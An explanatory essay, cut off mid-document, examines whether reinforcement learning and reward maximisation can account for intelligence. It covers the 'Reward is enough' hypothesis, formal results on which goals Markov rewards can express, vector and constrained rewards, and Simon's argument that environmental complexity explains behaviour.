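# Is reinforcement learning a sufficient account of intelligence? Reward, environment, entropy and interaction between agents

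## What reinforcement learning is, and what "reward is enough" claims

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can learn, by trial and error, to maximise a reward. At each step, the agent receives the reward as a single number that measures progress towards a goal. The idea has its roots in psychology experiments on how rats and pigeons change their behaviour when they are rewarded with food. Researchers have since used RL to build some of the best-known AI programs, including ones that beat human champions at Go and the video game StarCraft II.

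*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) made a much larger claim for the idea. It proposed that perception, language, social skill and the other abilities that people associate with intelligence all exist because they help an agent to collect reward. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, who wrote the paper, worked at DeepMind, the London AI laboratory, and Sutton was one of the pioneers of RL. Critics replied within two months, and the argument has continued since.

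### The reinforcement learning problem

RL divides the world into an agent and an environment. The agent receives observations and chooses actions. The environment is everything else that responds to those actions, even the body of the animal or robot. For a squirrel, the agent is the decision-making system in its brain, which receives sensations and sends out motor commands. The squirrel's paws, the nuts, the weather and the other squirrels are all part of the environment.

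The agent and the environment take turns. At step t the agent has a history Hₜ of every observation and action so far, and it chooses an action Aₜ = α(Hₜ), where α is its policy, the rule that turns a history into an action. The environment then produces the next observation, Oₜ₊₁ = ε(Hₜ, Aₜ, ηₜ), where ηₜ stands for chance. Silver and colleagues use this very general version, in which the agent may see only part of the world. They also limit the agent's memory and let time pass while it thinks, so a lion may attack an animal that is still deciding whether to flee.

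Reward enters as a special observation, one number per step. A kitchen robot might receive a high number whenever a person looks in and finds the kitchen clean. A chess program might receive 0 on every move until the last, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The agent tries to maximise the total over time, which researchers call the return, and often they count later rewards for less. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the return in this form:

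G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the next three rewards are 0, 0 and 1. The return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. If the reward of 1 had come first, the return would have been 1.

Discounting keeps the return finite when the interaction never ends. If rewards are at most 1 and γ is 0.9, for instance, the return cannot exceed 10. Discounting also makes later rewards count for less. In Murphy's example, where γ is 0.99, an agent that reaches a reward of 1 in 15 steps has a return of 0.86, and an agent that takes 17 steps has a return of 0.84. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts. Researchers sometimes use other measures, such as a plain sum over a fixed number of steps or the average reward per step.

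The same policy can produce different returns because chance plays a part. The RL problem is to find the policy with the highest expected return, the average over everything that might happen. The agent has to learn by trying actions, whereas a supervised learning system is given examples labelled with the right answer. Sometimes the agent has to try actions that look worse than its current best option, since it cannot otherwise find out whether they are better.

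When a reward arrives only at the end of a long game, the agent seems to have very little to learn from, so many RL methods use a value function, an estimate of the return that the agent can expect from its present situation. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), Sutton described it to the psychologist Stephen José Hanson as a player's intuitive sense of how the game is going, which rises and falls with every move even though the rewards are all zero until checkmate. The agent improves the estimate by comparing it with the one it makes a moment later. If it put its chance of winning at 0.5 before a move and at 0.7 after it, the earlier figure was probably too low, and a method with a step size of 0.1 would raise it by a tenth of the difference, to 0.52. Over many games, the effect of wins and losses spreads back from the last move to the first.

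### Why a rich environment calls for many abilities

AI researchers have usually given each ability its own goal, such as labelling objects correctly for vision, or parsing sentences or predicting words for language. Silver and colleagues replace these goals with one. They hypothesise that one can understand intelligence, and the abilities that go with it, as "subserving the maximisation of reward by an agent acting in its environment".

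"Reward is enough" starts from AI pioneer John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and treats a reward as a way to specify a goal. It then assumes that natural environments are so complex that an agent needs a wide range of skills to do well in them. If so, any behaviour that maximises reward in such an environment must include those skills, and nobody has to name them in advance or reward them one by one.

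A squirrel whose reward is satiation has to keep its hunger low. To do that, it must recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to bury them, remember the places, and mislead other squirrels about where the nuts are so that they aren't stolen. Even handling nuts is hard, because they vary in shape, branches get in the way, snow falls and paws get injured. The squirrel therefore needs perception, motor control, planning, memory and some social intelligence, even though its reward depends only on hunger.

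Silver and colleagues think that a single goal gives a deeper explanation than a list of separate ones. A theory that gives perception its own goal can describe how an animal tells crocodiles from logs, but not why the animal does so. If the goal is to survive or avoid pain, the reason is obvious. A single goal also helps to explain why an animal's abilities work together, which engineers have found hard to achieve when they build each ability separately.

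"Reward is enough" proposes that the same intelligent abilities would arise from many different rewards, including simple ones that have nothing to do with intelligence. This is much stronger than the claim that somebody could devise a reward for any given behaviour to maximise, for instance by giving an agent reward for each grammatical sentence it produces. That weaker claim is true but not very interesting. In the paper's example, an agent receives +1 each time it collects a round pebble. To do this well, the agent may need to tell round pebbles from other stones, find its way to beaches and understand how the tides move pebbles. To do it better still, it may need to persuade people to help, drive vehicles, quarry rock and shape new pebbles, or found a corporation that collects them.

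The argument depends on the agent maximising reward. A mediocre pebble collector can walk up and down one beach, but an agent that keeps finding ways to collect more will run into geology, engineering and other people. The argument gives no reason to expect advanced abilities in an agent that stops well short of that. It also depends on a rich environment, because even a perfect collector needs hardly any skill in a bare room with ten pebbles on the floor. Lecture slides from McGill University, which borrow the paper's title, *Reward is Enough*, describe the paper as a thought experiment and conclude that the natural world is rich enough but most environments in RL research are not. The slides also suggest "Interaction + Goals are enough", which may be a better slogan.

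"Reward is enough" uses AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, as its main evidence. Earlier researchers had split Go into openings, shape, tactics and endgames, each with its own methods, and struggled to combine them. AlphaZero's only reward stayed at 0 until the final move, then became +1 or −1. By learning to maximise that reward, it discovered new opening sequences, played surprising shapes, handled how local battles affect one another, and learned to play safe when ahead. The same algorithm learned different skills in chess, including piece mobility and king safety. The paper also cites smaller cases, such as agents that learned to recognise objects and navigate in order to raise their scores in Atari games.

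AlphaZero is a good example of what the hypothesis describes. From one sparse reward, it learned a set of skills that people had named and studied separately, and it learned them already integrated. But Go has a few fixed rules and a clear winner, and "Reward is enough" calls such environments far narrower than the ones animals face, so extending the result from Go to the natural world is an extrapolation.

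TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) made a more basic objection, that the claim is too vague to mean much. It argued that "Reward is enough" offers no specific evidence and only repeats that known solutions are consistent with reward maximisation. The objection has some merit, because an observer can nearly always find some reward that a sensibly behaving animal appears to maximise, and finding one proves little. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) raises a related problem, that rewards internal to the agent help to explain behaviour already observed but cannot be measured directly. The pebble example is more useful because it is easier to prove wrong. If it is right, an experimenter could change the reward, keep the same rich environment, and see much the same abilities appear. If they did not appear, that would count against the hypothesis, although a defender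 could still blame the learning method.

### The hypothesis and the conjecture

That defence is open because Silver and colleagues make two separate claims. The hypothesis is about how to understand intelligence. It leaves open how to obtain an agent that maximises reward, and they allow that this may need algorithms nobody has yet discovered. The conjecture is that powerful RL agents will in practice develop sophisticated intelligence if they learn in complex environments. If the conjecture is true, they write, it provides a complete pathway to artificial general intelligence, a machine that can flexibly achieve many kinds of goals as people do.

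The two claims are easy to confuse because "reinforcement learning" names both a problem and the methods for solving it. "Reward is enough" compares the term to "mountain climbing", which can mean the problem of getting up a peak or the ropes and pitons that climbers use. The hypothesis is about the problem. In the interview with Hanson, Sutton said, "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." Hanson had asked why the paper did not explain how an agent builds an internal model of its world. Sutton answered that an agent needs such a model to get reward, so reward drives it to build one, but how to build it is a separate question about methods.

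"Reward is enough" offers no guarantee of sample efficiency for its conjecture, meaning how much experience an agent will need before it does well. According to the paper, the speed of learning depends on the environment, the algorithm and the algorithm's built-in assumptions, and one can construct environments in which learning fails.

A combination lock illustrates the difficulty. Suppose the lock opens only after one particular sequence of twenty left or right turns, and the agent receives a reward of 1 when it opens and no sign of partial success before that. The reward defines the problem completely, and the best policy is just a list of twenty turns, but the reward gives the agent almost no help in finding that list. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences, and an agent with no other information will have to try about half of them on average. With forty turns, there are more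 than a trillion sequences.

Silver and colleagues reply that most environments give an agent more to learn from. A value function turns a rare reward into an estimate that the agent can use at every step. The agent can also learn to predict its observations and use the predictions to plan, and it can watch what other agents do. This reply is reasonable, but it qualifies the paper's title, because the reward sets the goal while a good part of the learning may come from other signals.

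### Evolution and within-lifetime learning

"Reward maximisation" can also mean either evolution, which changes a population over many generations, or within-lifetime learning, in which an individual changes its behaviour through its own experience. Silver and colleagues describe both as reward maximisation, treating reproductive success as one possible reward, and mutation and the mixing of genes as one way to maximise it. Evolution may then explain the brain a baby starts with, and trial-and-error learning may explain how it becomes an adult brain.

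Beyond that abstract description, the two have little in common. Natural selection does not require any individual to learn. Animals with useful inherited traits leave more offspring, so those traits spread. The feedback amounts to a count of descendants, roughly one result per life. A learning animal gets feedback all the time, from hunger, pain or warmth, and its own brain changes in response. Evolution also shaped the signals that the animal learns from. Squirrels that avoided hunger tended to have more descendants, so squirrels today avoid hunger without keeping track of how many descendants they have.

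The difference matters whenever somebody credits reward for an ability. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn that lions are dangerous. "Reward is enough" accepts that some knowledge has to be innate, from evolution in an animal or from the designer in a machine. So the claim that reward explains why the gazelle runs is plausible if "reward" means the reproductive success of its ancestors, but false if it means anything this gazelle has received.

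"Reward is enough" predicts that learning will matter more as lives become longer and more varied. A person may be born in the Arctic or in Africa, hunt or farm, and face locusts or war, and no brain could hold at birth the detailed knowledge that each of those lives requires. That seems right, but it leaves open how much structure a brain needs at the start to learn so much afterwards. An engineer who copies only the learning will have to supply that structure in some other way, or find out by experiment that little of it is necessary.

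### Four senses of "sufficient"

Whether reward is sufficient for intelligence is therefore at least four questions, which need not have the same answer.

Sutton's reward hypothesis is that a reward can represent every goal. As *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, 2022) emphasises, this claim is separate from "reward is enough" and came earlier. It concerns which goals can be written as rewards, not which abilities arise when an agent pursues a reward.

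"Reward is enough" (2021) claims that reward explains why abilities such as memory and language exist. The hypothesis covers evolution as well as learning, so innate knowledge does not refute it.

The training question is narrower: does an individual need any training signal other than reward to become intelligent? "Reward is enough" also discusses innate knowledge and learning from predictions and from other agents, so its text is more cautious than its title, which a reader could easily take as a "no".

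The engineering question is whether RL offers a workable route to general intelligence, within an amount of experience and computing power that somebody can provide. This is the question the conjecture addresses. Silver and Sutton, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, have since founded companies based on ideas close to the conjecture. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that Silver left Google DeepMind and started Ineffable Intelligence, which is committed to reaching superintelligence through RL. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever in Europe. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton founded Oak Lab with Javed, his former student, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience rather than from people. The funding reflects investors' confidence, but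 it is not evidence that the conjecture is true.

These questions can have different answers. Even if no reward could capture certain goals, a squirrel's hunger might still explain its memory. If infants need a good deal of inherited structure, evolution could have produced that structure by maximising reproductive success, so the explanatory claim could still be true even though the training claim was false. Engineers might also one day build a general intelligence with RL even if animals became intelligent for other reasons.

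The expressive and engineering questions are linked. As Bowling spells out, if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and rewards can express all goals, then solving RL would be enough to build AI. But solving RL is demanding, because it means finding good policies across all the environments that matter, and some of those may resemble the lock.

Critics do not always dispute the same claim either. *Reward is not enough* (2022) grants that RL has shown its power in a limited class of applications, but concludes that reward maximisation neither explains what people observe about intelligence nor gives a good basis for building effective, safe and robust agents. It therefore answers "no" to both the explanatory and the engineering question, though an argument for one answer does not automatically support the other.

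### Surprise, entropy and the rival accounts

One family of rivals to the reward account relies on two quantities from information theory. The first is surprise, which measures how improbable an observation was according to some model. If the model gave the observation a probability of p, the surprise is −log₂ p bits. An event of probability 0.5 has a surprise of 1 bit, one of probability 0.1 has 3.32 bits, and one of probability 1 has 0 bits.

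Entropy measures the uncertainty of a probability distribution by averaging the surprise of each possible outcome, weighted by how often that outcome occurs. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads has a surprise of only 0.15 bits and tails has 3.32, so the entropy is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. The biased coin has lower entropy because it is easier to predict.

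Surprise depends on the observer's model as well as on the world. An observer who wrongly believes the biased coin is fair has a surprise of 1 bit at every toss, whereas one who knows the true odds averages 0.47 bits. An agent can therefore reduce its surprise by improving its model or by acting so that its observations are more predictable.

The reward account has three main alternatives. One explains intelligence mainly by the structure of the environment, though reward may still be present. Its argument is that a fairly simple agent can behave in complicated ways when its surroundings are complicated.

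Another rival account describes intelligence as reducing entropy or surprise. Its best-known form is the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which proposes that systems that persist act as if they minimise an upper bound on surprise.

A third view is that intelligence arises from interaction between many agents that compete, cooperate and adapt to one another. When one agent improves, the others face a new problem, and researchers call the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum.

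Silver and colleagues respond briefly to each of these. They treat the choice of environment as secondary, object that minimising surprise cannot direct an agent towards a broad range of goals, and count other agents as part of the environment. The evidence for and against the four accounts comes from formal results, philosophical argument, experiments in simulated worlds, biology, and the behaviour of trained language models.

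## Formal results on which goals a reward can express

Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis is that any goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising an expected sum of rewards. Together with McCarthy's definition of intelligence, it would make RL sufficient for AI. Bowling and colleagues add that RL may also be necessary, because a system that can achieve every goal must in effect be maximising reward.

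The hypothesis was informal for years. Since 2021, several groups have stated it mathematically, and their conclusions vary considerably with what counts as a goal and how much of the past a reward can depend on.

### Tasks that no Markov reward can capture

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagined a designer, Alice, who wants a learning agent, Bob, to do a task. Bob responds only to reward, so Alice has to find a reward that will lead him to do it. Two of the paper's seven authors, Singh and Precup, also co-wrote "Reward is enough".

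Alice must use a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's latest step. Markov rewards are standard in RL, partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly that an agent would struggle to learn a reward that depended on the full history.

A task is harder to define. "Reach the goal quickly" doesn't distinguish an agent that walks into a fire from one that never leaves the start. Abel and colleagues therefore tried three richer definitions of a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories, which are the sequences of states and actions an agent goes through. An example of the third is "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or else reach the halfway point in under twenty". For each definition, they proved that there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward can express the task.

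Their most instructive example needs only two states and two actions. The agent must choose each action in exactly one of the states, like the "exclusive or" of logic. Picture two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, where pressing either button takes the agent to the other room. The agent should press a different colour in each room, and it doesn't matter which colour goes with which room. A Markov reward for this environment consists of four numbers, one for each button. Leaving out discounting, a round trip earns:

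- red, then blue (acceptable): L_red + R_blue
- blue, then red (acceptable): L_blue + R_red
- red, then red (unacceptable): L_red + R_red
- blue, then blue (unacceptable): L_blue + R_blue

The two acceptable policies together earn the sum of all four numbers, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy earns 10, the unacceptable ones must earn 20 between them, so at least one of them earns 10 or more. Discounting doesn't change this, since it shrinks the right-hand room's numbers by the same factor in every policy's total.

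Such tasks also occur outside puzzles. Abel and colleagues generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, with each set defining a task. The environments were small, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov reward could not express some of the tasks, and the share it could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The tasks were not sampled from what designers want, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the problem comes up in practice.

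The same paper gives a method for deciding whether a suitable reward exists. It first calculates how often each policy visits each state, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying these visits by the rewards and adding up the results gives the policy's expected return, so the requirement that acceptable policies beat the others becomes a list of linear inequalities. Linear programming either finds rewards that satisfy them or shows that none exist. It runs in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. If Alice may use only a finite set of reward values, the problem becomes NP-hard, and no polynomial-time method is known for any NP-hard problem.

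The method requires a full description of the environment. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This is a practical limitation, because engineers often use RL when they don't know the environment in advance.

### The Markov Reward Theorem

Bowling and colleagues started from preferences rather than policies. They treated a goal as a preference between histories of what happens, or between lotteries over those histories, which somebody could state before knowing anything about the environment. They proved that a Markov reward can reproduce such a preference if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms.

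Four of the axioms come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s:

- Completeness: given any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. It can't find them incomparable.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers an apple to a banana, and a banana to chocolate, also prefers an apple to chocolate.
- Independence: an agent that prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
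- Continuity: if a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as a banana for certain.

A preference that satisfies these four axioms has a utility function u, which gives each history a number and ranks lotteries by their expected utility. Because u scores whole histories, Bowling and colleagues needed a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, to break it into a reward for each step. The axiom requires that putting the same step t in front of two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, which depends on the step but not on the futures. If one future is 4 units better than the other and γ(t) is 0.9, it must be 3.6 units better once the step is in front.

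With all five axioms in place, the utility of a history obeys a simple recursion:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here t·h means step t followed by the history h. If the step has a reward of 2 and a γ of 0.9, and what follows is worth 10, the whole is worth 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. Applying the rule repeatedly gives the discounted return, except that the discount can vary from step to step. A γ of 0 means nothing afterwards counts, as at the end of a game, and a γ of 1 throughout gives a plain sum of the rewards. The discount therefore follows from the goal, and the engineer is not free to choose it.

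The two-room task breaks the fifth axiom, which lets an earlier step weaken a preference but not reverse it. After red in the first room, blue is better than red in the second, but after blue in the first room, blue is worse than red in the second.

The theorem identifies which goals have a Markov reward, but it neither confirms nor refutes the reward hypothesis, because no theorem can prove that everything people mean by "goal" satisfies the axioms. Someone who thinks that cyclical or incomplete preferences don't count as goals can accept the hypothesis, while someone who thinks that a person can sensibly value justice and mercy without ranking them will reject it.

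The result also depends on how Bowling and colleagues interpret the hypothesis. They count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some point on, its outcomes are always at least as good. Two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches are therefore equally good. This rules out another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples, which required a reward that would distinguish between two such policies.

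A reward has no meaning apart from the preferences it produces. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to sentences and preferences to what the sentences mean, so two different rewards can express the same goal. Small changes to a reward can also change the goal by accident. In their example, a runner training for a marathon adds the goal of beating the previous day's time. Unless she also penalizes herself for getting slower, her best policy is to repeatedly slow down and then improve.

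### Goals that break the axioms

A designer who writes down a Markov reward assumes that the goal satisfies all five axioms, whether or not they suit it. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) ask researchers to keep this assumption in mind. They call the reward hypothesis one of three "dogmas", along with the field's focus on environments rather than agents and its view of learning as a search for a final solution. They doubt the Completeness axiom because it may be impossible to measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale.

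They doubt Independence because of a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so Independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million to prefer the 11% chance of $1 million too. Bowling and colleagues reply to such evidence that people's behavior is a separate matter from their goals. That reply is fair if people regard their choices as a mistake, but less so if they stand by both after thinking about it.

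Transitivity is hard to dispute for one person, but a group's majority preferences can easily violate it. Suppose three people rank three answers as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no single score can match all three majority preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) makes this point about reward models, which learn to score responses from people's pooled comparisons. A model that describes the responses too coarsely cannot distinguish some of them, but a finer description leads to cycles like this one, which no score can fit.

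Constrained goals conflict most clearly with Independence. Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) raised them as a challenge to the reward hypothesis. Suppose an animal can forage, which gives 1 unit each of food and risk, or hide, which gives 0 of both. It wants as much food as possible, but its average risk may not exceed 0.5. If it forages with probability p, its average food and average risk are both p, so it does best by foraging half the time.

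With a single reward in place of the goal, the animal gets a for foraging and b for hiding. Its expected reward is pa + (1 − p)b, a straight line in p. The animal should therefore always forage if a is larger and always hide if b is larger. If they are equal, every value of p is equally good, including p = 1, which breaks the limit. No choice of a and b makes p = 0.5 the only best policy. Subtracting a penalty for risk doesn't help, because a penalty of 0.9 per unit leaves foraging worth 0.1 and a penalty of 1.1 leaves it worth −0.1.

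The same animal violates Independence. It prefers hiding to foraging all the time, which breaks the limit. If each option is mixed half and half with hiding, the preference reverses, because foraging half the time is within the limit and brings in 0.5 food, while hiding mixed with hiding brings in none. The animal also violates Continuity. It ranks foraging a quarter of the time between foraging half the time and foraging all the time. Any gamble between those last two has an average risk above 0.5 unless it is certain to give foraging half the time, so no gamble is exactly as good as foraging a quarter of the time.

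The ways round this need more than a fixed reward. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) proved that no fixed Markov reward can express a class of goals that includes constrained ones, and recast the problem as a game in which the reward keeps changing. For the foraging animal, the penalty could rise whenever average risk was above 0.5 and fall whenever it was below. The animal would then switch between foraging and hiding, and its average risk could settle near 0.5.

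Another option is an entropy bonus, which adds to the agent's score for choosing actions unpredictably. If foraging and hiding have equal rewards, the bonus makes tossing a fair coin the only best policy, because that has the highest entropy. However, the bonus depends on the agent's own action probabilities, not on anything the agent receives, so it falls outside the hypothesis as Sutton stated it. According to *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026), whether such bonuses violate the axioms depends on what Independence covers. They are consistent with it if it applies only to chance events in the environment, and not to the agent's own randomising.

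### The case for vector rewards

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that reward matters but think it should be a vector, a list of separate numbers for things like food, water and safety. "Reward is enough" allows for several objectives by giving each a weight and adding them up. Vamplew and colleagues object that a weighted sum can never select some reasonable compromises.

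Suppose an animal must spend the season in one of three places. The north valley offers 10 units of food and no water, the south valley offers 10 units of water and no food, and the riverbank offers 4 units of each. The animal can survive only at the riverbank. If food has weight w and water has weight 1 − w, the valleys score 10w and 10(1 − w), and the riverbank scores 4. At least one valley always scores 5 or more, so no choice of weights gives the riverbank the highest score.

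This example is a problem for weighted sums but not for single rewards in general, because a designer could set the reward to the smaller of the two amounts, which is 4 at the riverbank and 0 in the valleys. The difficulty returns when the amounts build up over time. If the animal gathers one unit of either food or water each day, and wants the smaller of its two totals to be as large as possible, the right choice today depends on what it has already gathered. A Markov reward cannot depend on those totals unless the animal's current state includes them.

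Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that if a goal ranks policies by their expected totals on several rewards, a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only when the goal amounts to maximising a weighted sum of those totals. Except in trivial cases, this excludes maximising the worst total, counting how many targets a policy meets, and maximising one total while keeping another above a minimum. It also excludes strict priorities, such as a taxi company's rule that no saving of time justifies any extra danger to passengers. With any finite weight on safety, a large enough saving of time would outweigh some extra danger.

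Skalse and Abate found a similar limit for risk. A person might prefer a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this caution with a utility that rises more slowly as the amount grows, such as a logarithm. Skalse and Abate proved that if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their returns can differ only by a shift and a change of scale. A designer therefore cannot find a second Markov reward whose return is the logarithm of the first reward's return.

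"Reward is enough" seems to contradict this, since it lists risk-averse utilities among the things a single reward can represent. Both claims can be true, because if the whole amount arrives at the end, as in a one-off bet, the designer can set the reward to the logarithm of that amount. Skalse and Abate acknowledge such cases but point out that the designer has to know the environment in detail and that the reward would encourage different behaviour in other environments.

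They also describe goals about what an agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". In any one environment, a designer could list the states from which the agent cannot return and penalise them. But no single reward expresses such a goal in every environment, unless the goal is trivial.

These failures come from a particular kind of reward rather than from learning by trial and error. Skalse and Abate cite RL algorithms that already handle several of these goals, including strict priorities and constraints.

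Vamplew and colleagues' second argument is about learning. An animal that receives a reward of 7 can't tell from the total how much came from food and how much from water. An agent that has learned about each separately can change its behaviour almost at once when water becomes urgent, but one that has seen only the total has to learn again. I think this is their best argument, and it holds even when a single reward expresses the current goal perfectly.

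Their third argument, that a single reward is just the special case of a vector with length one, is weaker. An agent that receives a list of numbers still needs some way to rank the lists, and a single reward could express that ranking too if it satisfies the axioms. Otherwise, the agent has given up at least one of them. In *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (2023), a short version of the argument, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues consider whether an agent with a single reward might develop separate internal rewards. They think it more practical for engineers to supply these, and they also favour vector rewards for safety reasons.

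They agree with Silver and colleagues that a single reward can account for knowledge, learning and imitation, and accept that it can give rise to language. But they doubt that it can account for the full complexity of human language, in which a speaker may want to persuade somebody without losing their trust.

### Do living things violate the axioms?

Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that living things violate both Completeness and Independence. On Completeness, they observe that evolution keeps producing organisms that live in different ways, and that nothing ranks grass above or below grasshoppers. That seems true, but the axiom concerns one agent's preferences, and no individual organism chooses between being grass and being a grasshopper. The argument is therefore stronger against describing evolution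 as maximising a single reward than against describing an individual animal that way.

Hamidi and Deacon's argument about Independence is more serious. They treat hunger, temperature and other drives as constraints to satisfy rather than quantities to maximise, because these drives have lethal limits. They accept that several drives are not a problem in themselves, since a fixed formula can combine them into one number and the animal's state can account for changes in their importance. The foraging example shows that constraints are different.

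But the foraging example works only because its limit applies to an average. An animal that reaches a lethal body temperature dies, whatever its average temperature has been. A reward for staying alive covers that case and satisfies Independence. To apply the argument to real animals, one would need to show that they cap their average risk instead of trading it off against food. Hamidi and Deacon cite evidence that brains carry several separate reward signals, but this does not show that animals cap their average risk. They say they are using the reward hypothesis's axioms to describe a kind of goal that it was not designed to capture, rather than contesting the hypothesis on its own terms.

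### Rewards with memory

Many of the counterexamples disappear if the reward can depend on the past. Bowling and colleagues show that a goal needs only the four older axioms to have a reward of the following form, where h·t is the history h followed by the step t:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

The reward for each step is the amount it adds to the utility of the agent's whole history. If a step raises that utility from 6 to 6.5, the reward is 0.5. The rewards always add up to the utility of everything so far. The fifth axiom therefore limits only rewards without memory. However, calculating a reward from the whole history may require a complete record of the past, which no real agent or observer could keep for long.

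A reward can often express these goals if the state includes a little memory. In the two-room task, the state can include the last button pressed, with a reward of 1 whenever the agent presses the button of the other colour. For the cautious gambler, the state can include its winnings so far. For the foraging animal, the state could include what it did yesterday, with a reward of 1 for foraging after a day of hiding, −1 for foraging two days running, and 0 for hiding. The best policy is then to alternate, which keeps average risk at 0.5.

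This last reward works only because the designer had already solved the problem. If the limit changed to 0.3, the designer would have to work out a new schedule and a new reward. Adding memory also doesn't change the animal's underlying preferences, which still violate Independence. A reward on the enlarged state can make one good policy optimal without ranking the other policies as the original goal does.

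### What expressiveness can show about intelligence

Silver and colleagues anticipated much of this in a footnote warning readers not to confuse the reward hypothesis with their own claim about abilities. Their examples, such as collecting pebbles or keeping hunger low, are easy to express as rewards, so the existence of other goals that aren't does not refute their claim.

The results weaken the argument that rewards can express all goals and that solving RL would therefore be enough for AI. If "RL" means maximising a Markov reward, some clear instructions cannot be expressed as a reward, so even a perfect RL agent could not be given them. If rewards can depend on history, the only goals they cannot express are those that break one of the four older axioms, and it is debatable how many of those an intelligent agent needs to pursue.

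A proof that rewards can express every goal would not show that reward explains intelligence either. Skalse and Abate note that any fixed rule for choosing an action in each state is the best policy under some Markov reward. The designer can give a reward of 1 for every action that follows the rule and 0 for every other action. This works whether the rule plays excellent chess or repeatedly drives a robot into a wall. Abel and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers next ask whether reward can induce the right kinds of cognition, not just the right behaviour. Whether it can depends on the environment as well as the reward, as the example of the pebble collector in a bare room showed.

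## The argument that the environment does the explaining

An ant walking home across a beach climbs steep slopes at an angle, goes round pebbles and stops when it meets another ant. Its path looks complicated when drawn, but the ant may be following only a few rules, such as heading roughly for home and going round obstacles. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, described this ant in *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of a book first published in 1969. He argued that the path is complicated because the beach is complicated, and that the ant itself is quite simple.

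Simon meant this as a testable hypothesis. An engineer could build a machine with the ant's size, senses and way of moving, give it a few rules for slopes and obstacles, and compare its path with the ant's. If a much simpler machine behaved the same way on the same beach, the complexity of the ant's cells wouldn't matter.

He then made the same claim about people, that their behaviour looks complex mainly because their environment is. He limited the claim to thinking, although he believed it of the whole person. He also counted a person's memory as part of the environment, which makes the claim much easier to accept. A chess master's thousands of remembered positions then belong to the environment, and the master consists of little more than some fixed limits and a way of using what is stored. RL researchers usually count what an agent has learned as part of the agent, and by that definition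 the chess master is complex.

The beach alone doesn't explain why the ant goes home, since a pebble on the same beach doesn't. The dunes affect the ant's route, but it would head for a different place if the nest moved. It must also be able to adjust its course, or it would get stuck at the first obstacle. Simon accepted this, and wrote that behaviour reflects the environment in the light of the agent's goals. His view is therefore compatible with the claim that intelligence serves reward, though the two differ over whether the environment or the goal explains more.

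### Which environments are rich enough

"Reward is enough" depends on the environment more than its title suggests. If the hypothesis is right, an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles and one rewarded for collecting nuts will both need perception, memory and planning in the natural world, and both will need very little in a bare room. Which abilities the agents develop therefore depends much more on the environment than on the reward, which explains only why they develop any at all.

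In her McGill lecture slides on the paper by Silver and colleagues, Precup counts the natural world, and perhaps some simulated worlds, as rich enough. This is sensible, but it gives an example of a rich environment without defining one. If an agent in a detailed simulation failed to develop language, a defender could always reply that the simulation wasn't rich enough.

A definition could avoid this problem by measuring what an environment requires before anyone trains an agent in it. Suppose the best possible pebble collector on a certain coast gathers 70 pebbles a day, and the best possible collector without a memory gathers 40. Memory then adds 30 pebbles a day on that coast. In a bare room with ten pebbles on the floor, both collectors gather ten, so memory adds nothing. Researchers can calculate such differences for small environments but not for the natural world, which is the environment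 that matters most to the argument.

### Is the claim circular?

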